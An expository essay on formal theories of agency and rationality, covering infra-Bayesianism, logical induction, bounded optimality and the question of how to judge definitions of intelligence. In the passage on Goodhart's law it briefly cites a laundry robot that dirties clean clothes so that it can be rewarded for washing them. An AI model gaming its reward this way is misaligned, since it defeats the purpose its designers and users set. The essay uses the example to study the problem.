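Both examples assume that the true environment belongs to the agent's class. This often fails in practice, since the world is more complicated than any agent that has to model it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop around 2020, replaces each exact hypothesis with a convex set Λ of environments, one that contains every random mixture of its members. The value of a policy under Λ is its value in the worst of them:

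V(π, Λ) = min V(π, μ) over all μ in Λ.

Adding mixtures of a set's members to the set Λ doesn't change a policy's worst-case reward V(π, Λ), because an average is never below the minimum. An agent with weights w(Λ) on several such sets maximises Σ w(Λ) V(π, Λ), so it is Bayesian about which set is right and minimax within each set. Its regret under Λ is the highest worst-case reward any policy could achieve, minus that of its own policy.

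For example, suppose an agent predicts 10,000 bits and earns 1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one and 1/2 for passing. One hypothesis is that the bits in even positions follow a certain rule, while the bits in odd positions can be anything. If this is true, following the rule on the even bits and passing on the odd ones guarantees 7,500. An ordinary Bayesian would have to assign probabilities to the odd bits as well, and if those probabilities were badly wrong, its conclusions about the rule could suffer. If the agent has ten such hypotheses, each with a different rule, it can run Hedge over the ten corresponding policies. By the bound in the previous section, it earns at least 7,393 on average if any of the ten is true, whatever produces the odd bits.

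Hedge is enough here only because the agent's predictions don't affect the bits. Kosoy has proved regret bounds that grow roughly like √T for slot machines whose payouts may vary within unknown convex sets, when the hypothesis classes are similar to those in linear regression. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published a more general theory that also covers agents in environments with finitely many states. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but together they determine which classes allow regret to grow like T raised to a power below 1. The theory ignores how hard the policy is to compute. There is still no comparable bound for a class as rich as AIXI's, with convex sets in place of exact environments.

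The approach deals with environments outside the agent's class, but it doesn't remove traps. If the two worlds with irreversible actions are separate hypotheses, the regret is as large as before. If they belong to one set, the best guarantee is 0 per step, which the agent achieves by tossing a coin. Its regret is then zero by definition, although its prospects are the same as before. Someone still has to decide which uncertainties go inside a set, and if the set contains too much, the agent can guarantee almost nothing.

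### Agents inside their environment

AIXI's class contains only computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so the class excludes any environment that contains a second AIXI. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem, because each player's prior should give some weight to the strategies the other players actually use. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor constructed a class of strategies that contains all the computable ones and also the Bayes-optimal strategies for a wide range of priors over the class. In unknown computable games, players who use Thompson sampling over this class come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

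These agents still choose their actions from outside the world. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) argues that this separation causes the subjectivity that Leike and Hutter found, because the result depends on which interpreter connects AIXI's program to its environment. He proposes describing the agent and its surroundings as one task and choosing the weakest hypothesis about it. That removes the interpreter, but weakness also depends on a vocabulary, so some of the subjectivity seems to remain.

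AIXI can also be made to predict its own actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter studied such a variant in 2025 and proved that several failures suspected to arise when AIXI is part of its world do occur in this framework. The same year, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, argued that self-prediction also has an advantage, because an agent that is uncertain about its own program can learn about other agents that run similar programs.

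For example, suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the other runs the same program and will make the same choice, and otherwise expects it to defect. Its expected score is then 1.8 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. But if it treats the other's choice as fixed, as an agent outside the world would, defecting gives it 1 more point than cooperating, whatever the other does. The optimal action therefore depends on whether the definition lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world.

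## What is good reasoning for an agent with limited computing power?

The agents in the previous section could be ignorant of their environment but not of mathematics. AIXI, for example, chooses as if it had already worked out every consequence of its beliefs. Real reasoners have limited time to compute, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this. Suppose someone who can't compute the 87,653rd digit of π assigns a probability of 1/10 to its being a 7. If it is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. By the laws of probability, P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, so this person should be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it isn't a 7, the probability should be 0. Either way, 1/10 violates the laws of probability, even though it seems the most sensible answer.

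*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this kind of ignorance *logical uncertainty*. Thinking for longer reduces it, whereas no amount of thinking reveals how an unseen coin landed. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can also make a certain profit from anyone who offers bets on it at 1/10, so by this standard everyone who doesn't know all of mathematics is irrational.

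### The best program for a given machine

One approach is to evaluate programs instead of beliefs or single decisions. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian call a program *boundedly optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the given environments. Suppose a machine has 10 seconds to choose a move. One program finds a move worth 10 points but takes 12 seconds, so it scores nothing. Another finds a move worth 7 points in 8 seconds, and a third immediately finds a move worth 5. If these are the only programs, the second is boundedly optimal. On a machine 1.2 times as fast, the first would finish in time and be boundedly optimal instead.

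A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be best. This makes bounded optimality attainable by definition, unlike perfect rationality. But a slightly faster machine or a different deadline can change which program is best.

*Asymptotic bounded optimality* ignores constant differences in speed, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. Let V(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a machine k times as fast as M. Program l is asymptotically boundedly optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

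V(l, kM, n) ≥ V(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀.

Under this weaker definition, we can prove that one program is good enough for every deadline. Suppose we have the best program for each time limit but don't know the deadline. We can run the programs for limits of 1, 2, 4, 8, … seconds in turn and keep the latest answer. If the deadline is 100 seconds, we need to finish the 128-second program to be sure of doing at least as well as the best 100-second one. That takes 1 + 2 + … + 128 = 255 seconds in total on the original machine, or about 64 on one four times as fast. For any deadline of T seconds (at least 1), the total is less than 4T, so k = 4 is always enough.

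Both definitions require the designer to know the environments and find the best program for them. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that this moves the decision problem from the agent to the designer, who may face the same difficulties. The definitions also don't specify what a program should believe about the digits of π.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

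Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the Dutch book standard by limiting the bookmaker's computing power. Their definition has four parts.

1. A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, it might publish all theorems of arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters.
2. A *market* gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 dollars each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability.
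3. A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it takes on day n grows at most like a fixed power of n.
4. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. The value on day n has to be checked in every *plausible world*, meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved by day n.

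A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that the exact time limit is not crucial.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 and gains 50 cents every day afterwards, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from two sentences, A and B, that nobody ever proves. If it buys 10 shares in A at 20 cents and 10 in B at 30 cents, it pays $5. Once a proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

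The number of shares a trader buys must change continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". It would buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, and so profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must trade nothing at some price in between, and the market can be set at that price.

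### Distant digits of π

Let the n-th sentence state that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit by day n. Assume that about a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that this remains true for every selection of them that an efficient trader could make. (Nobody has proved this, but the known digits look random.)

Suppose the n-th sentence costs 15 cents on day n for infinitely many n. A trader can start with $1, wait for such a day, and sell 0.1 shares for each dollar it owns. Its wealth then grows by 1.5% if the digit is not a 7 and shrinks by 8.5% if it is. It waits until someone has computed the digit before it bets again, so it never risks more than its original dollar. If 100 of the first 1,000 digits are 7s, it ends up with

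1.015⁹⁰⁰ × 0.915¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92 dollars,

and its wealth continues to grow without limit. If the price were 5 cents infinitely often, a similar trader could profit by buying. The same argument works for any fixed distance from 10 cents, so the price of the n-th sentence on day n must approach 10 cents. The price of each sentence later moves to 0 or 1, once its digit is known.

### What follows from one criterion

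Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 informal criteria for good reasoning from the literature on logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. Many of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the algorithm did not meet the criterion.

| Informal wish | Exact consequence | Trader that would profit otherwise |
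|---|---|---|
| Beliefs settle down | The price of every sentence converges | Buys when the price is low and sells when it is high |
| Beliefs are consistent in the end | The limiting prices obey the laws of probability | Buys proved theorems for less than $1 |
| The reasoner sees patterns before it has proofs | If a program can quickly list theorems, the price of the n-th on day n tends to $1 | Buys cheap theorems from the list and waits for the proofs |
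| Beliefs respect known relationships | If exactly one sentence in each group is true, the prices in the n-th group on day n add up to nearly $1 | Buys or sells one share of each |
| The reasoner keeps an open mind | A sentence that nobody can prove or refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1 | Buys one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, and so on |

The third row is the reason for the name "logical induction". Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes a moment to write down, even if checking it takes longer than the age of the universe. For large enough n, the market gives the n-th such sentence a price near $1 by day n, long before the program has finished. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust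 Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

In the last row, the trader spends at most $1 in total. If the price fell to 0, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world. For a similar reason, the limiting prices are at least a fixed positive multiple of the probabilities that Solomonoff's universal prior assigns. No program can compute the limiting prices or the prior, but the market's daily prices are computable and approach their limits.

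*Calibration* needed a more careful definition. Roughly, if the market prices infinitely many sentences near 80 cents and the share of true ones converges, it converges to about 80%. Without the convergence condition, a market could look badly calibrated even when its prices are right. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each group are unpredictably either all true or all false. The right price for each new sentence is 50 cents. But each group contains about 90% of all the sentences so far, so at the end of a group the share of true sentences is either at least 90% or at most about 10%, rather than settling near 50%.

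Some of the wishes conflict. Haim Gaifman wanted a reasoner to approach certainty in a general claim as it confirms more and more instances of it. No computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit, so the criterion does not include Gaifman's wish. The algorithm is also inefficient and does not choose which questions deserve more thought, and it is unclear whether it meets the last two wishes. The list works like the conditions in Brun's recipe for explication, except that trying to satisfy it also showed that no definition could meet every wish. Ten of the wishes follow from a single condition and did not have to be added one by one, which seems good evidence for the definition.

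### An algorithm that finds the prices

It isn't obvious that any market meets the criterion, because traders react to the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues built one from three components.

The first component sets prices that limit how much a single trader can gain. It uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. If the trader buys 3 − 10p shares of a sentence at a price of p dollars, the fixed point is 30 cents, where it buys none. If it buys at every price, the fixed point is $1, where buying can't make a profit. The component searches for prices close enough to a fixed point to limit the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, which adds up to at most $1 over all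 days.

The second component scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a budget of b dollars. The third combines all efficient traders into one firm, which gives trader number k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b) and considers only the first n traders on day n. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too. The first component sets prices so that the firm cannot exploit the market, which means that no efficient trader can.

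This proves that the criterion can be met, but the algorithm is far too slow to be practical. It finds prices by trying one combination after another and checking each in every relevant world. With 50 sentences and prices in whole cents, it may have to try more than 10¹⁰⁰ combinations and check each in up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) worlds.

### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. One could have it choose the option with the highest expected reward, but claims about what reward an untaken option would have given are never tested. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which this matters. An agent can take a sure reward of 1/2 or a second option that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure reward on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice in advance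 and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define rationality without reference to untaken options. In each round t, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as e_t and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* also recommends an option in each round and attaches an estimate, its *promise* h_t. The agent *rejects* the hypothesis in rounds where h_t > e_t. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

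- *No overestimation*: the average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds is at most 0 in the limit.
- *Coverage*: if the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The sum of r_t − h_t over the tests so far must tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

In other words, the agent may ignore an attractive promise only if it has good evidence that such promises are too high.

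Suppose that in each round the agent can take 0.6 for certain or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. The hypothesis "take the 0.6", with a promise of 0.6, is always accurate, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates are therefore at least 0.6 from some round on, and by the first condition its average reward must be at least 0.6. If the agent can't predict the digits, betting on them pays only 0.5 on average, so it must take the 0.6 in nearly every round. If the certain reward is 0.4 instead, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 does better than promised on average, so the agent must learn to bet.

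Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has accumulated. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance that shrinks over time but has an infinite total, so it can eventually bid enough to be tested again. If the hypotheses take time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

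That extra factor is necessary whenever the agent repeatedly has more than one option and expects a reward below 1. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then reject this hypothesis without ever testing it. Putnam used the same argument against computable predictors.

The main theorems about rewards generalise the example with π. If the agent can efficiently find an option that guarantees a reward of at least L_t in round t, its average reward in the limit is at least the average of L_t. The same is true for options whose rewards look random to the agent, with their means in place of L_t. In the problem with the self-referential option, the agent therefore learns to take the guaranteed 1/2. Its regret is still 1/2 per round because the other option would have given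 1 each time, even though no deterministic program can get more than 1/2. This seems a good reason not to define rationality by regret when the environment can predict the agent.

When two such agents play a game, they can settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee by a fixed choice. In the previous section's game, defecting guarantees 1 point, so the agents can settle on cooperating for 2 points each. But they can also settle on outcomes barely better than 1 point, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will cooperate. The criterion also counts only the immediate reward of each choice, so it doesn't address traps.

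### How long does it take?

All these guarantees concern the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed in any way on finitely many days. A market could therefore price every sentence at 0 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days and still meet the criterion, so the criterion is useless for testing whether a reasoner is doing well now. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise concede that their agents need to behave reasonably only in the limit.

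The algorithm does better than the criterion requires. The firm gains less than $1, and its members' weighted losses can't exceed $2 in total, since the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. So trader k with budget b can't gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 20 with a budget of $1, that limit is about $6.3 million. The trader that sold digits of π at 15 cents would reach that sum after about 3,500 bets, so the market couldn't make this mistake many more times than that.

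But few interesting traders come so early in the list. If the list is in order of length, a trader whose program takes 1,000 bits is about number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the firm doesn't consider it until about day 10³⁰¹. Each bet on a distant digit also can't be settled until someone computes the digit. The objection about finite time therefore rules out using the algorithm, but it doesn't refute the criterion as an account of what reasoning should approach. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory would need upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do, and usable estimates of how much computation a given task takes, before it could predict the behaviour of real systems.

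Kosoy calls an algorithm *weakly feasible* if its running time is polynomial, and *strongly feasible* if it is fast enough to be useful in practice. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is weakly feasible but not strongly feasible, since it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps even for n = 10. The price search above is not even weakly feasible. The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues can make each decision in polynomial time if its hypotheses also run in polynomial time, but no theorem limits the number of decisions it needs before it chooses well.

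Kosoy notes that polynomial-time agents can come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in some simpler classes of environments, such as those with few states. She considers all known classes of this kind too limited for a general theory of agents. Nobody has yet combined a useful time limit with hypotheses as varied as those in logical induction.

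## When should a mathematical definition be trusted?

Logical induction earned some trust because a single condition implies ten separate properties that good reasoning should have. Nobody has drawn up such a list for most vague concepts. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a more general way to judge definitions in philosophy and the theory of agents. Her critics doubt that some of these concepts have useful exact definitions.

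### Judging definitions as scientists judge theories

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy informally describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants to turn this description into a completely formal definition and study its consequences. One reason to do this, according to Petillo, is that although anyone can join a conversation about whether a machine has "goals" or "understanding", disagreements become "a clash of intuitions" while the words stay imprecise.

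Kosoy conjectures that *natural* concepts have useful mathematical theories. She doesn't expect an exact theory for everything, and nobody looks for a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. But she counts intelligence as natural, partly because it does so much to shape the physical world. Her evidence is the track record of natural science and computer science. The conjecture's weak point is that "natural" is itself vague. If people call a concept natural only after someone has found a theory of it, no failure can count against the conjecture. To test it, they would have to decide which concepts are natural before looking for the theories.

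Kosoy would judge a philosophical theory by its simplicity and by its fit with intuition where intuition seems reliable because the cases are simple, familiar or much discussed. One can then apply the theory to new cases and see whether its answers come to seem right on reflection. Asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to keep trying everything, does badly on this test. Kosoy accepts that intuitions vary between people, which makes agreement harder to reach than in science.

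She also expects the first models to be grossly oversimplified. One reply in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* describes the method as making enough simplifying assumptions to solve the problem, then removing them. How much a simplified model supports a definition depends on whether its results still hold once the assumptions are removed. In binary classification, the VC dimension still determines which classes are learnable when no rule in the class is perfect, although the learner needs more examples. The theorem on translating natural latents gives its definition weaker support, because Alice's and Bob's latents can differ greatly if their predictions differ even slightly.

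### Support from the theory built on top

Kosoy's main example of a well-supported definition is *expected utility*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, that person chooses as if maximising the average of some numerical utility. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Kosoy thinks the theorem is only one piece of evidence for the definition, so critics miss the point when they attack the conditions one at a time or point out that people violate them, as they often do. She gives more weight to what researchers have built on expected utility, including game theory, control theory and reinforcement learning.

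On this view, a good objection would offer a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility cannot handle. Infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent prepares for the worst environment in a set, came from such a problem. Even so, one can rewrite it as expected utility in a game against an adversary who picks the environment. Kosoy applies the same standard to infra-Bayesianism itself, and presents the regret bounds in her master's thesis as a reason for more confidence in it. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, reports a similar experience. A formal principle gave its researchers many concrete technical problems, and progress on those made the philosophical picture clearer, which led to further technical progress. (This is the group's account of its own work.)

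A large body of theory is good evidence that a definition is fruitful in Carnap's sense. It is weaker evidence that the definition fits the original concept, because mathematicians can prove many theorems about a concept that nobody should want. Asymptotic optimality is again an example, since it has plenty of theory, and one of the theorems revealed the problem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Kosoy's standard therefore seems right if we consider what the theorems state as well as how many there are.

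### One theory or many tricks?

All this assumes that intelligence is something a general theory can describe. Some evolutionary psychologists think the mind is a bundle of specialised programs, such as ones for spatial relations, contagion and the mechanics of objects. If so, these programs might have too little in common for a general theory of intelligence to be useful.

Kosoy argues against this view using human history. Evolution selected human brains for solving prehistoric problems, yet people with much the same brains landed on the moon. If intelligence were a set of unrelated tricks, evolution should have produced tricks for prehistoric problems and almost nothing else. But if there is a simple general method, evolution had a reasonable chance of finding it by trial and error, and the same method would also work for building rockets.

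A commenter on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda proposed a view between the two, in which intelligence is a large collection of innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. The commenter compared it to the human body, which they said has no simple core but many features that help with handling all sorts of objects. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core: a spine, jointed arms and legs, and hands with fingers. She said the rest makes people more efficient at tasks they could already do somehow. She thought the intermediate view was plausible, but expected only a few innovations to matter if one ignores moderate differences in speed and efficiency.

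A large set of broadly useful tricks would explain the moon landing as well as a single method would, so the moon landing isn't evidence for one position over the other. Kosoy's answer also depends on how detailed the theory needs to be. We can ignore most of the tricks when working out whether a task is possible in a reasonable time, but not when predicting what a particular person can do.

She distinguishes the claim that intelligence has a mathematical theory from the claim that a simple algorithm can produce it, and she is less confident of the second. A definition of success can be exact even if every successful system has complicated internals. True risk, for example, applies equally to a one-line rule and to a network with billions of weights.

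Richard Ngo also questioned the first claim in his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*. The title is his name for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. The momentum of any object is its mass times its velocity. Fitness is a useful idea, but it depends on countless details of an organism's body and surroundings, and no simple formula covers them all. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. If he is right, we should expect rough generalisations about agents, not exact laws.

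Kosoy replied that the complexity of a theory should depend on how much information it takes to specify its subject. A theory of planets in general can be simpler than a description of the Earth, and similarly, a theory of agents in general can be simple even though a theory of human brains cannot.

The comparison with fitness is also less discouraging than it first appears. If two variants of an organism are equally common and one leaves 10% more offspring, its share in the next generation is 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. Biologists have built a rich mathematical theory on calculations like this, but the theory takes the 10% as given, and they have to study the organism to find that number. The guarantees in much of learning theory likewise take a hypothesis class, a prior or a pool of experts as given. So Kosoy seems right that exact and useful theorems exist, and Ngo may still be right that the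 inputs to those theorems contain most of what we want to know about a particular mind.

### Definitions that survive a search for exceptions

Carnap asked only that the exact concept be usable in most cases where people used the vague one. John Wentworth, co-author of the work on natural latents, set a stricter standard in his 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation*. He calls a mathematical definition the *True Name* of a concept if it still means what we intended when something optimises hard for it. He is concerned about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

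Suppose a definition agrees with the intended concept in all but one of a million cases. Someone who checks 100 cases at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the exception, but a program that searches all million for the highest score will find it if it scores highest. Similarly, the number of dirty clothes cleaned is a good measure of housework until something tries to maximise it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes a laundry robot that is rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes and therefore soils clean ones so that it can wash them again.

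The concept of information shows what passing the test involves. Let X be a secret number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and suppose an inspector wants to make sure that a message Y reveals nothing about it. If the inspector defines "reveals nothing" as zero correlation, a spy can send Y = X². This message is uncorrelated with X, but it shows whether X is 0, which raises the recipient's chance of guessing X from 1/3 to 2/3. If the inspector instead requires zero mutual information, the spy can't send X², because its mutual information with X is about 0.92 bits. Zero mutual information implies that X and Y are independent, so no method of guessing X from the message does better than 1/3.

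The definition holds up because the last step is a theorem about *every* method of guessing. Failing to find an exception is weak evidence that none exists, because a more determined search might find one, but a proof that covers all cases also covers the ones an optimiser would pick. Hedge's regret bound similarly holds even when an opponent chooses the losses, though it doesn't guarantee that low regret is what anyone wanted.

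The test is too strict for some purposes. A biologist sorting specimens only needs a definition of "fish" that works for the animals in the sea, because nobody is breeding animals to exploit flaws in the definition. The test seems most relevant when a definition will be the target of a powerful search, including a search for a proof or for a high-scoring policy.

Few definitions pass such a test at the first attempt. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Adam Shimi warns against formalising a concept while still confused about it, because researchers may pick the part that is easiest to write down and then spend their time on problems about the formula. This is a reason to do Carnap's first step properly, but not to wait until all confusion has gone. Gold's definition of learning a language left out most of what people mean by it, and this became clear largely because others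 could prove exactly what the definition ruled out.

### Six definitions of intelligence

Intelligence is a good test case because researchers have defined it in many ways. In 2019, François Chollet proposed defining it as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks. He does not measure skill itself, since a chess program, for example, may play well only because of vast training or built-in knowledge. Roughly, a system scores higher if the tasks it solves differ a lot from its training, and lower if it needed more prior knowledge and experience.

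He expresses the parts of this definition using Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that solves a task well enough in the final evaluation, and R the shortest program that does best in training. The *generalisation difficulty* of the task is

H(S | R) / H(S),

where H(S) is the complexity of S and H(S | R) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given R. If R is nearly a solution already, the ratio is close to 0. If R is no help, the ratio is 1.

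Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but not Chollet's formula for it. He points out that Chollet "proves no theorems" about the formula, and that the ratio of complexities it uses depends heavily on the programming language. Suppose the two complexities are 1 and 100 bits, so the difficulty, which is their ratio, is 1/100. In a language where every program has to begin with the same million-bit preamble, they become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty is almost 1. The invariance theorem limits how much each complexity can change, but it does not keep their ratio stable unless the programs are much longer than the preamble. One could choose a fixed language with little built-in knowledge, but no program can compute these complexities, even to within a fixed error.

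Chollet also used his idea to design the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that each come with only a few examples. The puzzles don't depend on his formula, and Gurevich thinks the approach as a whole doesn't either. When Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning, about the definition, Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but that it is unclear which real phenomenon it corresponds to. Valiant thinks no model could match the sprawling everyday concept of intelligence well, so anyone who proposes one should explain what important phenomenon it captures.

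Chen compares six kinds of definition using Carnap's four criteria. He wants a definition that allows fair comparisons between people and machines, so he takes fruitfulness to mean mainly whether researchers can test the definition on both. The table gives one of his objections to each kind.

| Intelligence as | Chen's objection |
|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | The scope is too narrow |
| Solving complex problems | What counts as complex varies between subjects |
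| Maximising reward | Human and machine rewards are not comparable |
| Adapting to environments | Bacteria and viruses adapt well |
| Learning efficiently | Children would be more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting | Weather forecasting systems would be intelligent |

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Chen argues that the reward definition favours greedy agents over a child who waits to get more marshmallows later. That is true if we count the reward at each step separately, but the value that AIXI maximises includes future rewards, so the patient child can score higher. The objection about bacteria is serious for a definition that divides things into intelligent and unintelligent, but less serious for Legg and Hutter's measure, which could give a bacterium a very low score. Chen also takes Chollet to assume unlimited data, which is hard to reconcile with a definition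 that measures efficiency relative to experience.

Chen himself proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. This excludes weather forecasting systems, since they gain nothing from their forecasts. But "benefit" seems to raise the same difficulty he found in "reward", because it isn't obvious what would count as an equal benefit for a person and a program. Carnap's criteria helped him find faults in every definition, but judging which faults matter most requires a more specific purpose.

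### What formal learning theory leaves to other methods

A definition can also be sound and still cover only part of its subject. In *Between History and Logic*, the philosopher Brendan Larvor argues that this is true of formal learning theory, the tradition of Gold's learner, as an account of scientific enquiry. He considers the theory valuable, especially for showing what can't be done. Gold assumed that the learner eventually sees every string in the language. This is unrealistic, but it strengthens impossibility results, because a language that no one can learn from all of its strings cannot be learned from only some of them.

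Larvor thinks several parts of scientific judgement will resist formal treatment. Scientists expect a good theory to explain everything in its field, but the boundaries of the field can move. For example, Galileo separated motion from the general study of change and united the physics of the Earth and the heavens. Larvor doubts that any general theory could determine such boundaries, because what unites primates as a subject is different from what unites physical processes. For the same reason, he doubts that one can formalise what he calls the *Whewell bonus*, the extra credit a theory gets for explaining something it was not designed to explain, since one would first have to know the theory's original scope.

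Larvor also objects that the learner in these models is passive. It receives facts ready for use, whereas scientists need practical skill to get reliable facts out of an experiment. Scientists with false beliefs may also never look for the evidence against them, as someone who thinks the heavens are perfect won't set up a screen to look for sunspots. Larvor knows of no learning theory that models this, but the theory of agents does. Leike and Hutter's agent with a dogmatic prior never tries the actions that would prove that prior wrong. Since at least one item on the list can be formalised, we should be cautious about declaring the others impossible, though experimental skill and the boundaries of a field look much harder to formalise.

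### Recognising a failed definition

These cases involve three different failures. The first is that no theorems follow from the definition. One can test for this by replacing the formula with a sentence in ordinary words and checking whether any conclusion is lost. Replacing Chollet's ratio seems to lose only brevity, while replacing the VC dimension would lose the fundamental theorem. A definition may lack theorems because it is new, so this failure is a reason to give it little weight for now, not to reject it.

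A definition can also fail because unintended objects satisfy it. For example, the policy of never doing anything is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, but no competent speaker would call it optimal. A definition can also exclude clear cases. A definition with either fault can still be useful. Zoologists gained a better theory by excluding whales from the fish, but they knew what they were giving up and what they got in return. If an unintended example comes as a surprise, the definition probably needs another condition, as Angluin's work on language learning and the later definitions of breadth show.

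The hardest failure to notice is a theorem that answers a different question, because the definition may be reasonable and the proof correct. One test is to assume the theorem is true and check whether the original question could still have either answer. The capacity bounds for neural networks fail this test as an explanation of generalisation, because they hold equally for networks trained on correct labels, which generalised, and networks trained on random labels, which did not.
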